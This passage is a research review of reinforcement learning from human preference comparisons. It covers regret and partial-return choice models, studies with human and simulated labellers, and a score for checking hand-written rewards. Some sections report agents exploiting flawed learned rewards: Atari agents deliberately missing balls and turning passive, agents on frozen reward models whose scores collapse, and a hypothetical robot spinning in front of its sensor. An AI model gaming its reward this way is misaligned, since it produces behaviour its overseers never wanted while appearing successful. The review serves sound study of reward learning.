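Suppose a crash has a reward of −10, a scrape −1 and everything else 0. A clip's partial return is the sum of its rewards, which is 0 for the car heading into the wall and −1 for the car that escapes with a scrape. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the clip of the car that is about to crash.

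A person might instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. To calculate this, we need the value of a state, V\*(s), which is the highest return an agent can expect from that state onwards. If nothing in the environment depends on chance, the shortfall, or regret, is

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

The first term is the best return available when the clip began, and the bracketed term is the best return still possible after what the car did.

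| | Heading into the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Value of the last state | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

The escape has no regret because a scrape was the best outcome still available. The regret model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of summed rewards. Under this model, the person is almost certain to choose the escape.

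The two models also make different predictions about less dramatic clips. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. But each step away loses a point and adds a step to the way back, which loses another, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts a 98 percent chance that a person prefers the steps towards the goal. The partial-return model has the same problem in chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game, because it can't distinguish good moves from bad ones in clips that stop earlier.

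When chance plays a part, regret depends on the quality of the decision and ignores luck:

regret = sum over all steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible. If a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 once in a thousand times, buying it has an expected return of −0.9 and a regret of 0.9, even if the ticket wins. A third model, change in expected return, includes the effect of luck. It adds the partial return to the value of the last state and subtracts the value of the first, which gives +99 for a winning ticket. When outcomes involve no chance, it equals regret with the sign reversed. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on the instructions they are given and the interface.

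### The delivery game

To test the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van drives around a grid. The episode ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. Coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. After driving the van through practice maps, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was often hard to work out.

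The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 for preferring hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, so the results describe people who understood the scoring and paid attention.

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically gave people's actual answer a probability of about 56 percent, and the partial-return model about 54 percent. Neither model predicted well, though the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

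They also fitted a more flexible model in which each ingredient has its own weight. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weight on the last state's value was 0.94 and the weight on the first state's value was −0.53. Both weights are 0 in the partial-return model, and they are 1 and −1 in the regret model. People therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the rewards within it, but they allowed for a difficult start only about half as much as the regret model assumes. Even the flexible model had a loss of 0.55. Assuming that some answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not improve any of the three models.

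These people considered where a state leads, whereas most reward writers in Hungry-Thirsty looked at how good each state was in itself. The tasks differ too much to show that comparing behaviour prevents this mistake, but people's comparisons suggest that they can take long-term consequences into account without calculating them.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the choices and computed the best driving policy for each. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best driving scores 1. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often.

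These results came after the researchers had collected extra data to help the partial-return model. With only the first round of data, that model always did worse than random driving, while the regret model was always near-optimal. The researchers then added comparisons in which one clip ended earlier than the other. Unlike pairs of equal length, these can show whether an extra move is good or bad.

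Regret also has a theoretical advantage. An agent might choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Under partial return, the size of the prize can therefore affect only how often people make mistakes. Someone who judges by regret will prefer both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe one to both when it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify the best policies, and that choices based on partial return sometimes don't.

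Simulations suggest that the difference between regret and partial return matters with limited data too. In 100 random versions of the game, a program judged the comparisons according to each model, and the researchers learned rewards from its answers using the same model. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving in 83 versions and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

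The main drawback of regret is that it takes a lot of computation, because calculating it requires the best policy for every reward function considered during training. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a set of policies prepared in advance, which was manageable for a grid and a reward with six weights but would be harder for a robot.

### When a learned advantage serves as the reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm looks for a number for each step such that the sums explain people's choices. If the choices depend on regret, the numbers that fit are the advantages of the actions:

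A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. In the task where every step has a true reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away from it has an advantage of −2.

The mistake is harmless if the learned score of the best action is exactly 0 in every state. No trajectory can then have a total score above 0, and an agent gets 0 only by choosing a best action every time, so the best policies stay the same. This holds for any discount factor.

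Such a reward also makes learning easier, because each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences. It is equivalent to the safe form of shaping by Ng and colleagues, with each state's value as the potential. In 100 gridworlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true reward. This may help explain why agents trained on comparisons do well even when the assumption about people is wrong. The useful shaping that contractors gave the Enduro agent may be an example.

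Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every score, so the learned scores may all be too high or too low. If all scores in the walking task are 1.5 too high, an agent gains a point each time it steps away and back, so it never finishes. In a task that should go on indefinitely, such as balancing a pole, scores that are too low can lead the agent to let the pole fall to avoid further negative scores. Both problems disappear if the agent takes the action with the highest score in each state, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action that is.

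In 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, Knox and colleagues tested agents that added up the learned scores against agents that took the highest-scoring action. The scores were learned from a program that compared stretches of behaviour by regret. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the task should end and whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total.

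They also let clips continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the best action's score closer to 0 but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing is still common.

The regret model also offers a different interpretation of how developers trained chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compared single replies, and the training treated each reply as a complete task, without considering later turns of the conversation. That is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but if the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct.

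### Mistaken beliefs about what comes next

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which requires them to understand how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often lack this understanding, and that agents may be most useful in those situations.

In one example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, with a small penalty for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. Someone who believes that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer the step to the left. If the grid doesn't wrap round, and the agent knows this and assumes the person does too, the agent will conclude that there is a large reward at the left edge and go to a dead end that the person never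 valued.

In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a false belief also shaped one participant's priorities. His goal was presumably just to get the can into the bin, but he thought the robot couldn't pick up a can that had fallen.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge by the bootstrapped return:

score = partial return + V(end)

Unlike V\*, V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, so it can be wrong. The software learns the reward and V as separate functions. If two clips take different routes to the same final state, V cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Clips that end in different states provide information about V. The agent keeps the reward, discards V and plans using its own knowledge of the environment. In chess, for example, a preference for capturing the queen should become part of V, and the reward should reflect only winning.

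The learned reward provably matches what the person wants under two main assumptions. Some reward function must be able to express the person's preferences about the whole future, and the person's choices between clips must agree with what they imagine would happen next.

In their experiment, two programs made the comparisons instead of people. Both had the same goal, which was for a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one program worked as if the grid wrapped round. The method recovered nearly the same reward from both sets of choices, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a grid with 25 cells, though the researchers had made the task harder by leaving out pairs that ended in the same cell. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same cell.

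The bootstrapped model also works if people judge by partial return, because V can then be 0 everywhere. It fails, as the other models do, if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment. Knox and colleagues tried a similar model on the delivery data, using the true optimal values instead of people's beliefs, and it did no better than the regret model. But they had taught the participants how the game works, so we can't tell from the data how much false beliefs matter elsewhere.

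### Teaching people to judge by a given model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a model instead of looking for a model that fits people. Participants learned the delivery game and its rewards as before, and the researchers then tested three ways of influencing how participants compared clips.

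The first was to show each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating the number requires the reward that the comparisons are meant to uncover.

The second was training, in which one group learned to calculate the "score so far" (the partial return) and another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still earn. When two clips start in the same state, the one with the larger "biggest possible final score" has the lower regret. Both groups practised on 18 pairs, received feedback on 12 of them and learned which considerations to ignore. In a follow-up, people had the same training but then judged a spaceship game with different rewards.

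The third changed only the wording of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each model, first for people who had no intervention and then for those who did.

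| Intervention | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the numbers and training people in the same game had significant effects for both models. The other two interventions had a significant effect only for partial return. In every experiment, people who had no intervention agreed more with regret than with partial return. This supports the finding from the earlier delivery study, and it left less room for the interventions to increase agreement with regret.

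Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, but their average rating for difficulty concentrating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They were also less confident in their calculations.

A final experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with the regret model from 66 to 61 percent. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. It raised agreement with that model from 68 to 69 percent. Neither change was significant.

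The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty because they treat every answer as separate evidence, when one person's 50 answers are likely to resemble one another. In the same-game training experiment, the researchers also excluded and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training. Trained participants also saw a question that named the quantity they had learned, so the measured effect of training includes the effect of rewording the question.

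### From better agreement to better behaviour

In most of the experiments, rewards learned from the influenced choices led to near-optimal driving more often. But better agreement with the model didn't always produce a better agent. People trained in partial return and tested in the same game gave answers that fitted the model much better, yet the learned rewards did worse than those from untrained people, probably because too few pairs showed one clip ending before the other. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with simulated answers. In the spaceship game, by contrast, training in regret improved the learned rewards without making people's choices agree more with regret.

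There is a good case for using the wording of the question to influence how people judge. "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify whether to judge the outcome or the decision, so two people with the same goal may answer differently. A more precise question can remove that ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues were in effect asking for partial return when they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip.

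People trained to follow a rule may apply it without agreeing with it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in regret gave their rule an average of 6.3. People trained in partial return gave theirs only 4.2, although about three quarters of their choices followed it. A person who applies the partial return rule to the two cars has to prefer the one about to hit the wall. That answer can still be useful if the algorithm interprets it as a judgement of partial return and other clips show the crash. If no other clip shows it, the person's knowledge that a crash was coming never reaches the reward model.

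Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. They could check the result in the delivery game because they had told participants what everything was worth. When people bring their own goals, researchers can't check the result this way, and an instruction to ignore future consequences might also change what people think is important. Asking about good decisions seems less intrusive, since people already tend to judge behaviour that way, but it works only if they can recognise a good decision.

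The researchers also suggest collecting answers to more than one question. Judgements of outcomes show that winning the lottery is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both if each answer is labelled with the question it addresses.

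## Simulated labellers tested against real people

The delivery game tested assumptions about human choice by asking people. Most research on learning from comparisons instead has a program answer using the true reward, as in the main tests of the rating method R4.

Researchers simulate labellers mainly because of cost. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes labels from the true reward as the standard approach and notes that experiments with people are costly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives scale and reproducibility as its reasons. Its largest dataset pairs 324 trajectories in every combination, for 52,326 comparisons. One person would need 58 hours to label them at four seconds each, which is roughly the pace of the contractors who judged Atari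 clips. The true reward also lets researchers score the trained agent immediately.

But the program has advantages that people lack. It has access to quantities that viewers can't see in a video, boredom doesn't affect its choices, and it is given a definition of good behaviour in advance. It also chooses by summed reward, as the usual Bradley-Terry model assumes, whereas people in the delivery game gave almost as much weight to where a clip ended. A learning method can therefore do well with simulated labels partly because it assumes the same choice rule that the program uses.

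### Adding human flaws to a program

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make simulated labellers more realistic. They started with a perfect labeller and added one flaw at a time:

- *Random choice*: the program picks a clip with the Bradley-Terry probability, so it sometimes prefers the worse one.
- *Mistakes*: it gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.
- *Skipped pairs*: it gives no answer if both clips score below a threshold, as a person might when both show a robot lying on the floor.
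- *Ties*: it calls two clips equal if their totals are close.
- *Recency*: it gives more weight to the end of a clip, as a person might who has half forgotten the beginning.

The first two flaws produce different errors. When two clips have total rewards of 10 and 9, the random chooser picks the worse clip 27 percent of the time. When the totals are 20 and 10, it does so less than once in 20,000 answers. The mistake-maker gets both pairs wrong equally often. The random chooser's reliability also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the task, but it turns the 10 and 9 into 100 and 90, and the random chooser then makes almost no errors on that pair.

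The recency labeller multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip. Suppose a walking robot starts well and stumbles in clip A, and recovers from a stumble in clip B:

| Step | Weight | Reward in clip A | Reward in clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain total | | 10 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 7.98 | 8.24 |

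The perfect labeller picks A, while the recency labeller picks B. In a clip of 25 steps, the recency labeller would give the first step only 8 percent as much weight as the last. Lee and colleagues treat this as short-sightedness, but a person might also reasonably pick B, because the robot ends the clip on its feet and will probably keep walking.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the system by Christiano and colleagues on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both usually did fairly well with labellers that were perfect, skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with labellers that made random choices or mistakes. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, labellers that skipped pairs or declared ties led to better agents than the perfect labeller did. A perfect labeller has to pick a winner even when the difference is negligible, so the reward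 model may learn distinctions that don't matter.

On the same task, PEBBLE learned most from pairs its reward models were uncertain about, although more of these pairs were ties. A simulated labeller answers a near-tie instantly, but people take longer when clips look similar, as they did with Cheetah. A rule for choosing pairs can therefore reduce the number of answers needed in simulation but waste time when people do the labelling.

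Lee and colleagues chose the flaws and their sizes instead of measuring them in people, and they acknowledge that each flaw on its own may not match real behaviour. Even with these flaws, every simulated labeller bases its answers on the true reward, so none represents a person who wants the agent to do something different.

### Contractors with their own idea of the game

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A program made the comparisons in most runs, and contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made them in the others.

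Beam Rider was the only game in which human answers led to a better agent than simulated answers did. In most games the results were similar, as Christiano and colleagues had mostly found a year earlier, but in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge human answers led to clearly worse agents. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers. When the researchers added errors at that rate to simulated labels, performance fell little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with rare rewards. In Pong and Breakout, the larger problem was that contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward therefore sometimes made it worthwhile to miss a ball on purpose and collect an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised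 deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

Wanting the character to stay alive is reasonable, but it counts as a failure here because the researchers measured success by game score, which the simulated labeller follows by definition. Still, the contractors presumably didn't want a passive agent or deliberate misses. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, which trapped some agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. A similar preference for visible progress had helped in the earlier Enduro experiment.

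Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. They don't give a derivation, but their labelling rate of 750 answers an hour allows a rough check. With an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, a choice between two clips gives about 0.71 to 0.53 bits, or roughly 540 to 400 bits an hour, and ties and unanswerable pairs lower the total. At 750 answers an hour, 6,800 answers take about nine hours. Adding expert demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

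### Labels from a crowd

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected human answers on a larger scale. They built a labelling platform and published crowdworkers' answers for 30 tasks, covering about 15 million steps of recorded behaviour. They object that earlier benchmarks relied on a scripted expert that could answer any number of questions, and they cite an experiment in which human and simulated labels often disagreed.

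Yuan and colleagues filtered the crowd's answers in two rounds to remove unreliable ones. Agents trained on the remaining answers performed competitively with agents trained on well-designed hand-written rewards. This is good evidence that a crowd can teach such tasks, at least after filtering. But a filter that rejects unusual answers could also remove answers from people who judge carefully but by a different standard.

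The same labels gave a less encouraging result in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026). The method tracks how uncertain a neural reward model is and asks the question with the highest information gain. In the main experiments, a program answered 60 questions on each of 12 tasks and got about 5 to 15 percent wrong. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of representing uncertainty, and for three of them, choosing questions by information gain was significantly better than asking random ones.

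When Zhou and Biyik used the Uni-RLHF labels instead, none of the five methods predicted held-out answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They think the likely cause is that the crowd mixed people with different preferences, while the methods assume a single labeller, but they did not test this. Frequent mistakes could have the same effect, and so could people who judge by something other than summed reward. Collecting all the answers for a task from one person would help separate these causes.

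### Random error and different standards

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25 percent. The figure comes from research on language models, so it may not hold for videos of robots. Two very different groups of people could also have the same rate of disagreement.

In one group, everyone has the same standard but gives a wrong answer at random with probability e. Two people then disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the comparisons, which is 25 percent if e is about 15 percent. At B-Pref's mistake rate of 10 percent, they would disagree on only 18 percent. In the other group, nobody makes mistakes, but about 15 percent of people have the opposite standard. Two people picked at random again disagree on 25 percent of the comparisons on average.

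We can distinguish these groups by repeating questions to the same person. People who err at random would change their answer a quarter of the time, while people with firm but opposite standards never would. When Lyu and colleagues repeated pairs of robot videos, people who had only a plain interface changed 21 percent of their answers, so individuals were considerably inconsistent, at least on that task.

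Collecting more answers reduces random error but doesn't reconcile people's different standards. Suppose 60 percent of users want a robot to hand over a cup quickly and 40 percent want it to move gently. The Bradley-Terry model will fit their answers by giving the quick handover a reward 0.4 higher, as if everyone slightly preferred it. An agent that maximises this reward will always be quick, even with the users who want it to be gentle. More answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change this behaviour.

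Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each labeller a trust value α, which the program learns together with the reward:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (S₁ − S₂)))

If the first clip's learned total is 2 higher, a labeller with α = 1 prefers it with probability 88 percent, one with α = −1 prefers it with probability 12 percent, and one with α = 0 chooses at random, which provides no information. Someone who consistently answers backwards, perhaps after mixing up the keys, is therefore as informative as a reliable labeller once the program reverses the answers.

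In one test, four labellers, one of whom consistently answered against the true reward, taught a simulated robot arm to sweep an object into a hole. Ordinary PEBBLE almost never succeeded, while the new method succeeded about 85 percent of the time. But reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which version is right. The method starts by trusting everyone equally, so it settles on the version that the majority supports. In a simpler test, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one opponent, and in none of 200 with one reliable labeller and three opponents.

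This approach makes sense only if everyone is trying to express the same goal. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers could override a legitimate minority view. A single trust value also can't describe someone who agrees with the others about collisions but disagrees about speed.

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) allow for users wanting different things by learning one reward for each group of similar users. Their program repeatedly assigns each user to the group whose reward best predicts that user's answers, then refits each group's reward mainly to its members' answers. A company would then have to check only a few versions of a robot's behaviour instead of one for every customer.

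The experiments had 30 users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. Agents trained with one reward for each of three or five groups of users satisfied users better on average than agents trained with a single shared reward or 30 individual ones. The least satisfied 30 percent of users were also better off. Individual rewards did worse because each user had given too few labels to learn from.

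Both papers used programs as labellers, so neither method has been tested on the kind of disagreement it is meant to solve. Kim and colleagues gave each simulated user fixed weights on three qualities, such as posture and speed, and left tests with real people to future work. Real users may not fall into a few clear groups, and their standards may change as they watch.

### High accuracy on comparisons and a bad agent

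A learned reward can predict nearly every answer correctly and still produce a bad agent. Researchers usually measure accuracy on comparisons held out from training. This measure, like Kendall's tau, counts every pair equally, although errors at the top of the ranking mislead an agent most.

Suppose a cleaning robot has 100 recorded trajectories with true returns of 0, 1, 2, ..., 99. In the worst one, the robot spins in front of its dust sensor. Learned reward A ranks this trajectory first and the other 99 correctly. Learned reward B puts the 50 worst trajectories in random order but makes no other errors.

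| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order, out of 4,950 | 4,851 (98%) | about 4,338 (88%) |
| True return of the top-ranked trajectory | 0 | 99 |

An agent that picks the trajectory with the highest learned reward does as badly as possible with A and as well as possible with B, although A is far more accurate.

If the recordings contain no spinning, A scores 100 percent and the test can't reveal the error. The agent may still discover spinning during training, and because the learned reward for spinning is high, it will spin more and more until that becomes its usual behaviour. More comparisons of the old recordings wouldn't help, however many people made them.

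Ibarz and colleagues saw this happen when they took the learned reward from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents found behaviour that the learned reward overvalued, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. Human error can't explain this, because the learned rewards came from runs with simulated labels. Only those runs were repeated, so only they offered a best run to choose.

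The researchers found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward. When labelling continued, new comparisons included the exploitative behaviour as soon as it became common, and these could correct the reward model. The endless rallies in Pong, where labelling also stopped early, fit this explanation.

Correct answers can also fail to show how much better one clip is than another. The correct answer is the same whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. To learn the difference, the reward model needs comparisons with clips of intermediate value. Ibarz and colleagues think this contributed to poor results in Seaquest, a submarine game, where the learned reward undervalued rescuing divers relative to shooting enemies.

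Zhou and Biyik found a mismatch in the other direction. With simulated labels, their five methods differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out answers, but agents trained on the resulting rewards performed about equally well, and nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, these agents learned from fixed recordings, without trying out new behaviour. When the recordings show only expert behaviour, such algorithms largely imitate it whatever the reward, so similar performance is weak evidence that the rewards were equally good. Agents free to explore might have exploited errors in some of the rewards.

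## Practitioners tune a reward with an expert's comparisons as a check

Practitioners can also use comparisons to check a hand-written reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) consider projects shared by a domain expert and a reinforcement learning practitioner. The expert knows what good behaviour looks like but usually can't write a reward function, so the practitioner writes it and has to find out from the expert what it should reward.

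In this method, the expert compares some recorded trajectories, the practitioner proposes a reward, and a program checks whether the reward ranks the trajectories as the expert did. The check needs no training, so it gives a result immediately and doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm. By contrast, the practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment had to train an agent before they could learn anything about a reward they had written.

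### A score for written rewards

The score is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC. It is Kendall's tau-b, applied to the pairs that the expert compared:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in which the trajectory the expert preferred has the higher return, and Q is the number in which it has the lower return. X counts the pairs with equal returns where the expert had a preference, and Y counts the pairs with different returns that the expert judged a tie. If the expert compares 15 pairs, and the preferred trajectory has the higher return in 12 and the lower return in 3, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

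A tie lowers the score less than a disagreement does. If two of the three disagreements were ties in the reward, the score would be (12 − 1) / √(15 × 13), or 0.79. A sparse reward that ties half the pairs and ranks the other half correctly scores 0.71, about the same as a detailed reward that ranks 85 percent of all pairs correctly. An algorithm may still struggle to learn from the sparse reward.

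Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Neither does the safe form of shaping that Ng and colleagues described, if both trajectories in a pair start from the same state.

Like any Kendall's tau, TAC gives every pair the same weight, however serious the disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues apply it to Knox's example of a reward that ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a car that stays parked. The reward ranks the other five pairs correctly, so it scores 0.67, which doesn't look alarming despite the seriousness of the error.

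The check can also miss a fault if none of the recorded trajectories show it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend recording varied behaviour, for example from partly trained agents. To find out how many trajectories an expert has to rank, they scored 54 Hungry-Thirsty rewards on small sets and on a set of 1,200. With 12 trajectories, which make 66 pairs, the ordering of the rewards had an average correlation of 0.83 with the ordering from the large set. With 25 trajectories, the correlation was 0.93. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a related check, in which a method called CARD tests whether rewards written by language models rank successful trajectories above failed ones.

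### Choosing between ready-made rewards

Muslimani and colleagues first tested TAC with 11 practitioners, who chose between two finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions. In all three, they could look at the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and watch the videos. In the first condition, the only other information was the two rewards themselves. In the second, participants also saw each reward's TAC. The third added a chart showing where the reward's ranking of the trajectories differed from the expert's.

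| Average | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1–7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Time taken | 661 s | 334 s | 393 s |

Accuracy and workload differed significantly between the first condition and the other two, but time did not. Every participant picked one of the two conditions with TAC as the easiest, and 73 percent liked the version with the chart best. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess", but three of the 11 chose correctly every time without the score.

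The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because no human expert took part. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's true score, the number of steps without hunger, and used the same score to decide which reward was better. A participant could therefore do well by picking the reward with the higher TAC, without understanding either reward. The choices were also fairly clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward spent roughly 30 to 50 steps per episode without hunger, compared with one or two for agents trained on the worse reward.

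The study shows that TAC can identify a bad reward when the expert's ranking is right, and that practitioners are willing to rely on it. The researchers note that the times exclude the work of producing the ranking, which a real expert would have to do.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting the reward's weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, the spacecraft simulation that Koppol and colleagues had also used. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight quantities: four changes (in distance from the landing pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs on the ground), use of the main engine, use of the side engines, crashing, and landing safely.

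One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of videos without seeing any numbers. The 11 participants, all with a master's degree or doctorate, watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted. They then adjusted the weights for as long as they liked. After every change, they saw the return of both trajectories in each pair. The control group of five saw only these returns, while the other six participants also saw the TAC.

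The control group therefore also had the expert's comparisons and could have counted the agreements themselves. The experiment tests how much it helps to add up the agreements into one number, but does not test how people would do without any comparisons. Nobody trained an agent while tuning, because that would have taken too long. In ordinary work, a practitioner would eventually watch an agent and might notice a bad reward that way.

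The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and counted how often the lander touched down with at least one leg on the pad. The average was 20 percent for the control group and 63 percent for the group with TAC. Average workload on NASA-TLX was 4.07 in the control group and 2.81 with TAC, about 30 percent lower. Part of that difference may come from the question about how successful people felt, since they can take a rising score as a sign of success.

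Tuning was still a lot of work. Participants adjusted the weights 50 times on average without TAC and 44 times with it, and individuals ranged from 5 to 89. The person who made only five adjustments had TAC and ended up with a reward that trained the agent to land every time.

Some of the final weights look like mistakes. One person in the control group gave 20 points for crashing, and another rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. Someone in the TAC group also rewarded moving away and stopped after 16 adjustments with a score of 0.42. This person could see from the score that the reward disagreed with the expert, but not which weight caused the disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues suggest extending TAC to single features for this reason.

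The groups are so small that the averages depend on very few people. In the control group, agents trained with four of the rewards never landed on the pad, and those trained with the fifth landed there 99 percent of the time. In the TAC group, the rates were 100, 100, 99, 60, 17 and 0 percent. Five rewards led to landings at least half the time, and four of those came from the TAC group. If TAC made no difference and the five successful rewards were distributed at random among the participants, at least four would still fall in the TAC group 18 percent of the time.

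The researchers' own test uses the exact landing rates and gives a p-value of 0.042. The test is one-sided, meaning it counts only differences in favour of TAC, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Even the one-sided value would rise to about 0.08 if the reward that landed 17 percent of the time had never landed. Participants with TAC also rated themselves as somewhat more experienced in designing rewards (5.8 against 5.0 out of 7). That difference wasn't significant, but 11 people are too few to rule out that it affected the result. The result is encouraging and fits the first study, but the 43-point difference is a very uncertain estimate.

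The individual results also give a rough idea of what a particular score is worth:

| TAC of the final reward | Landings on the pad, for each reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.6 to 0.74 | 0%, 0%, 17%, 99%, 100% |
| 0.75 or higher | 60%, 99%, 100% |

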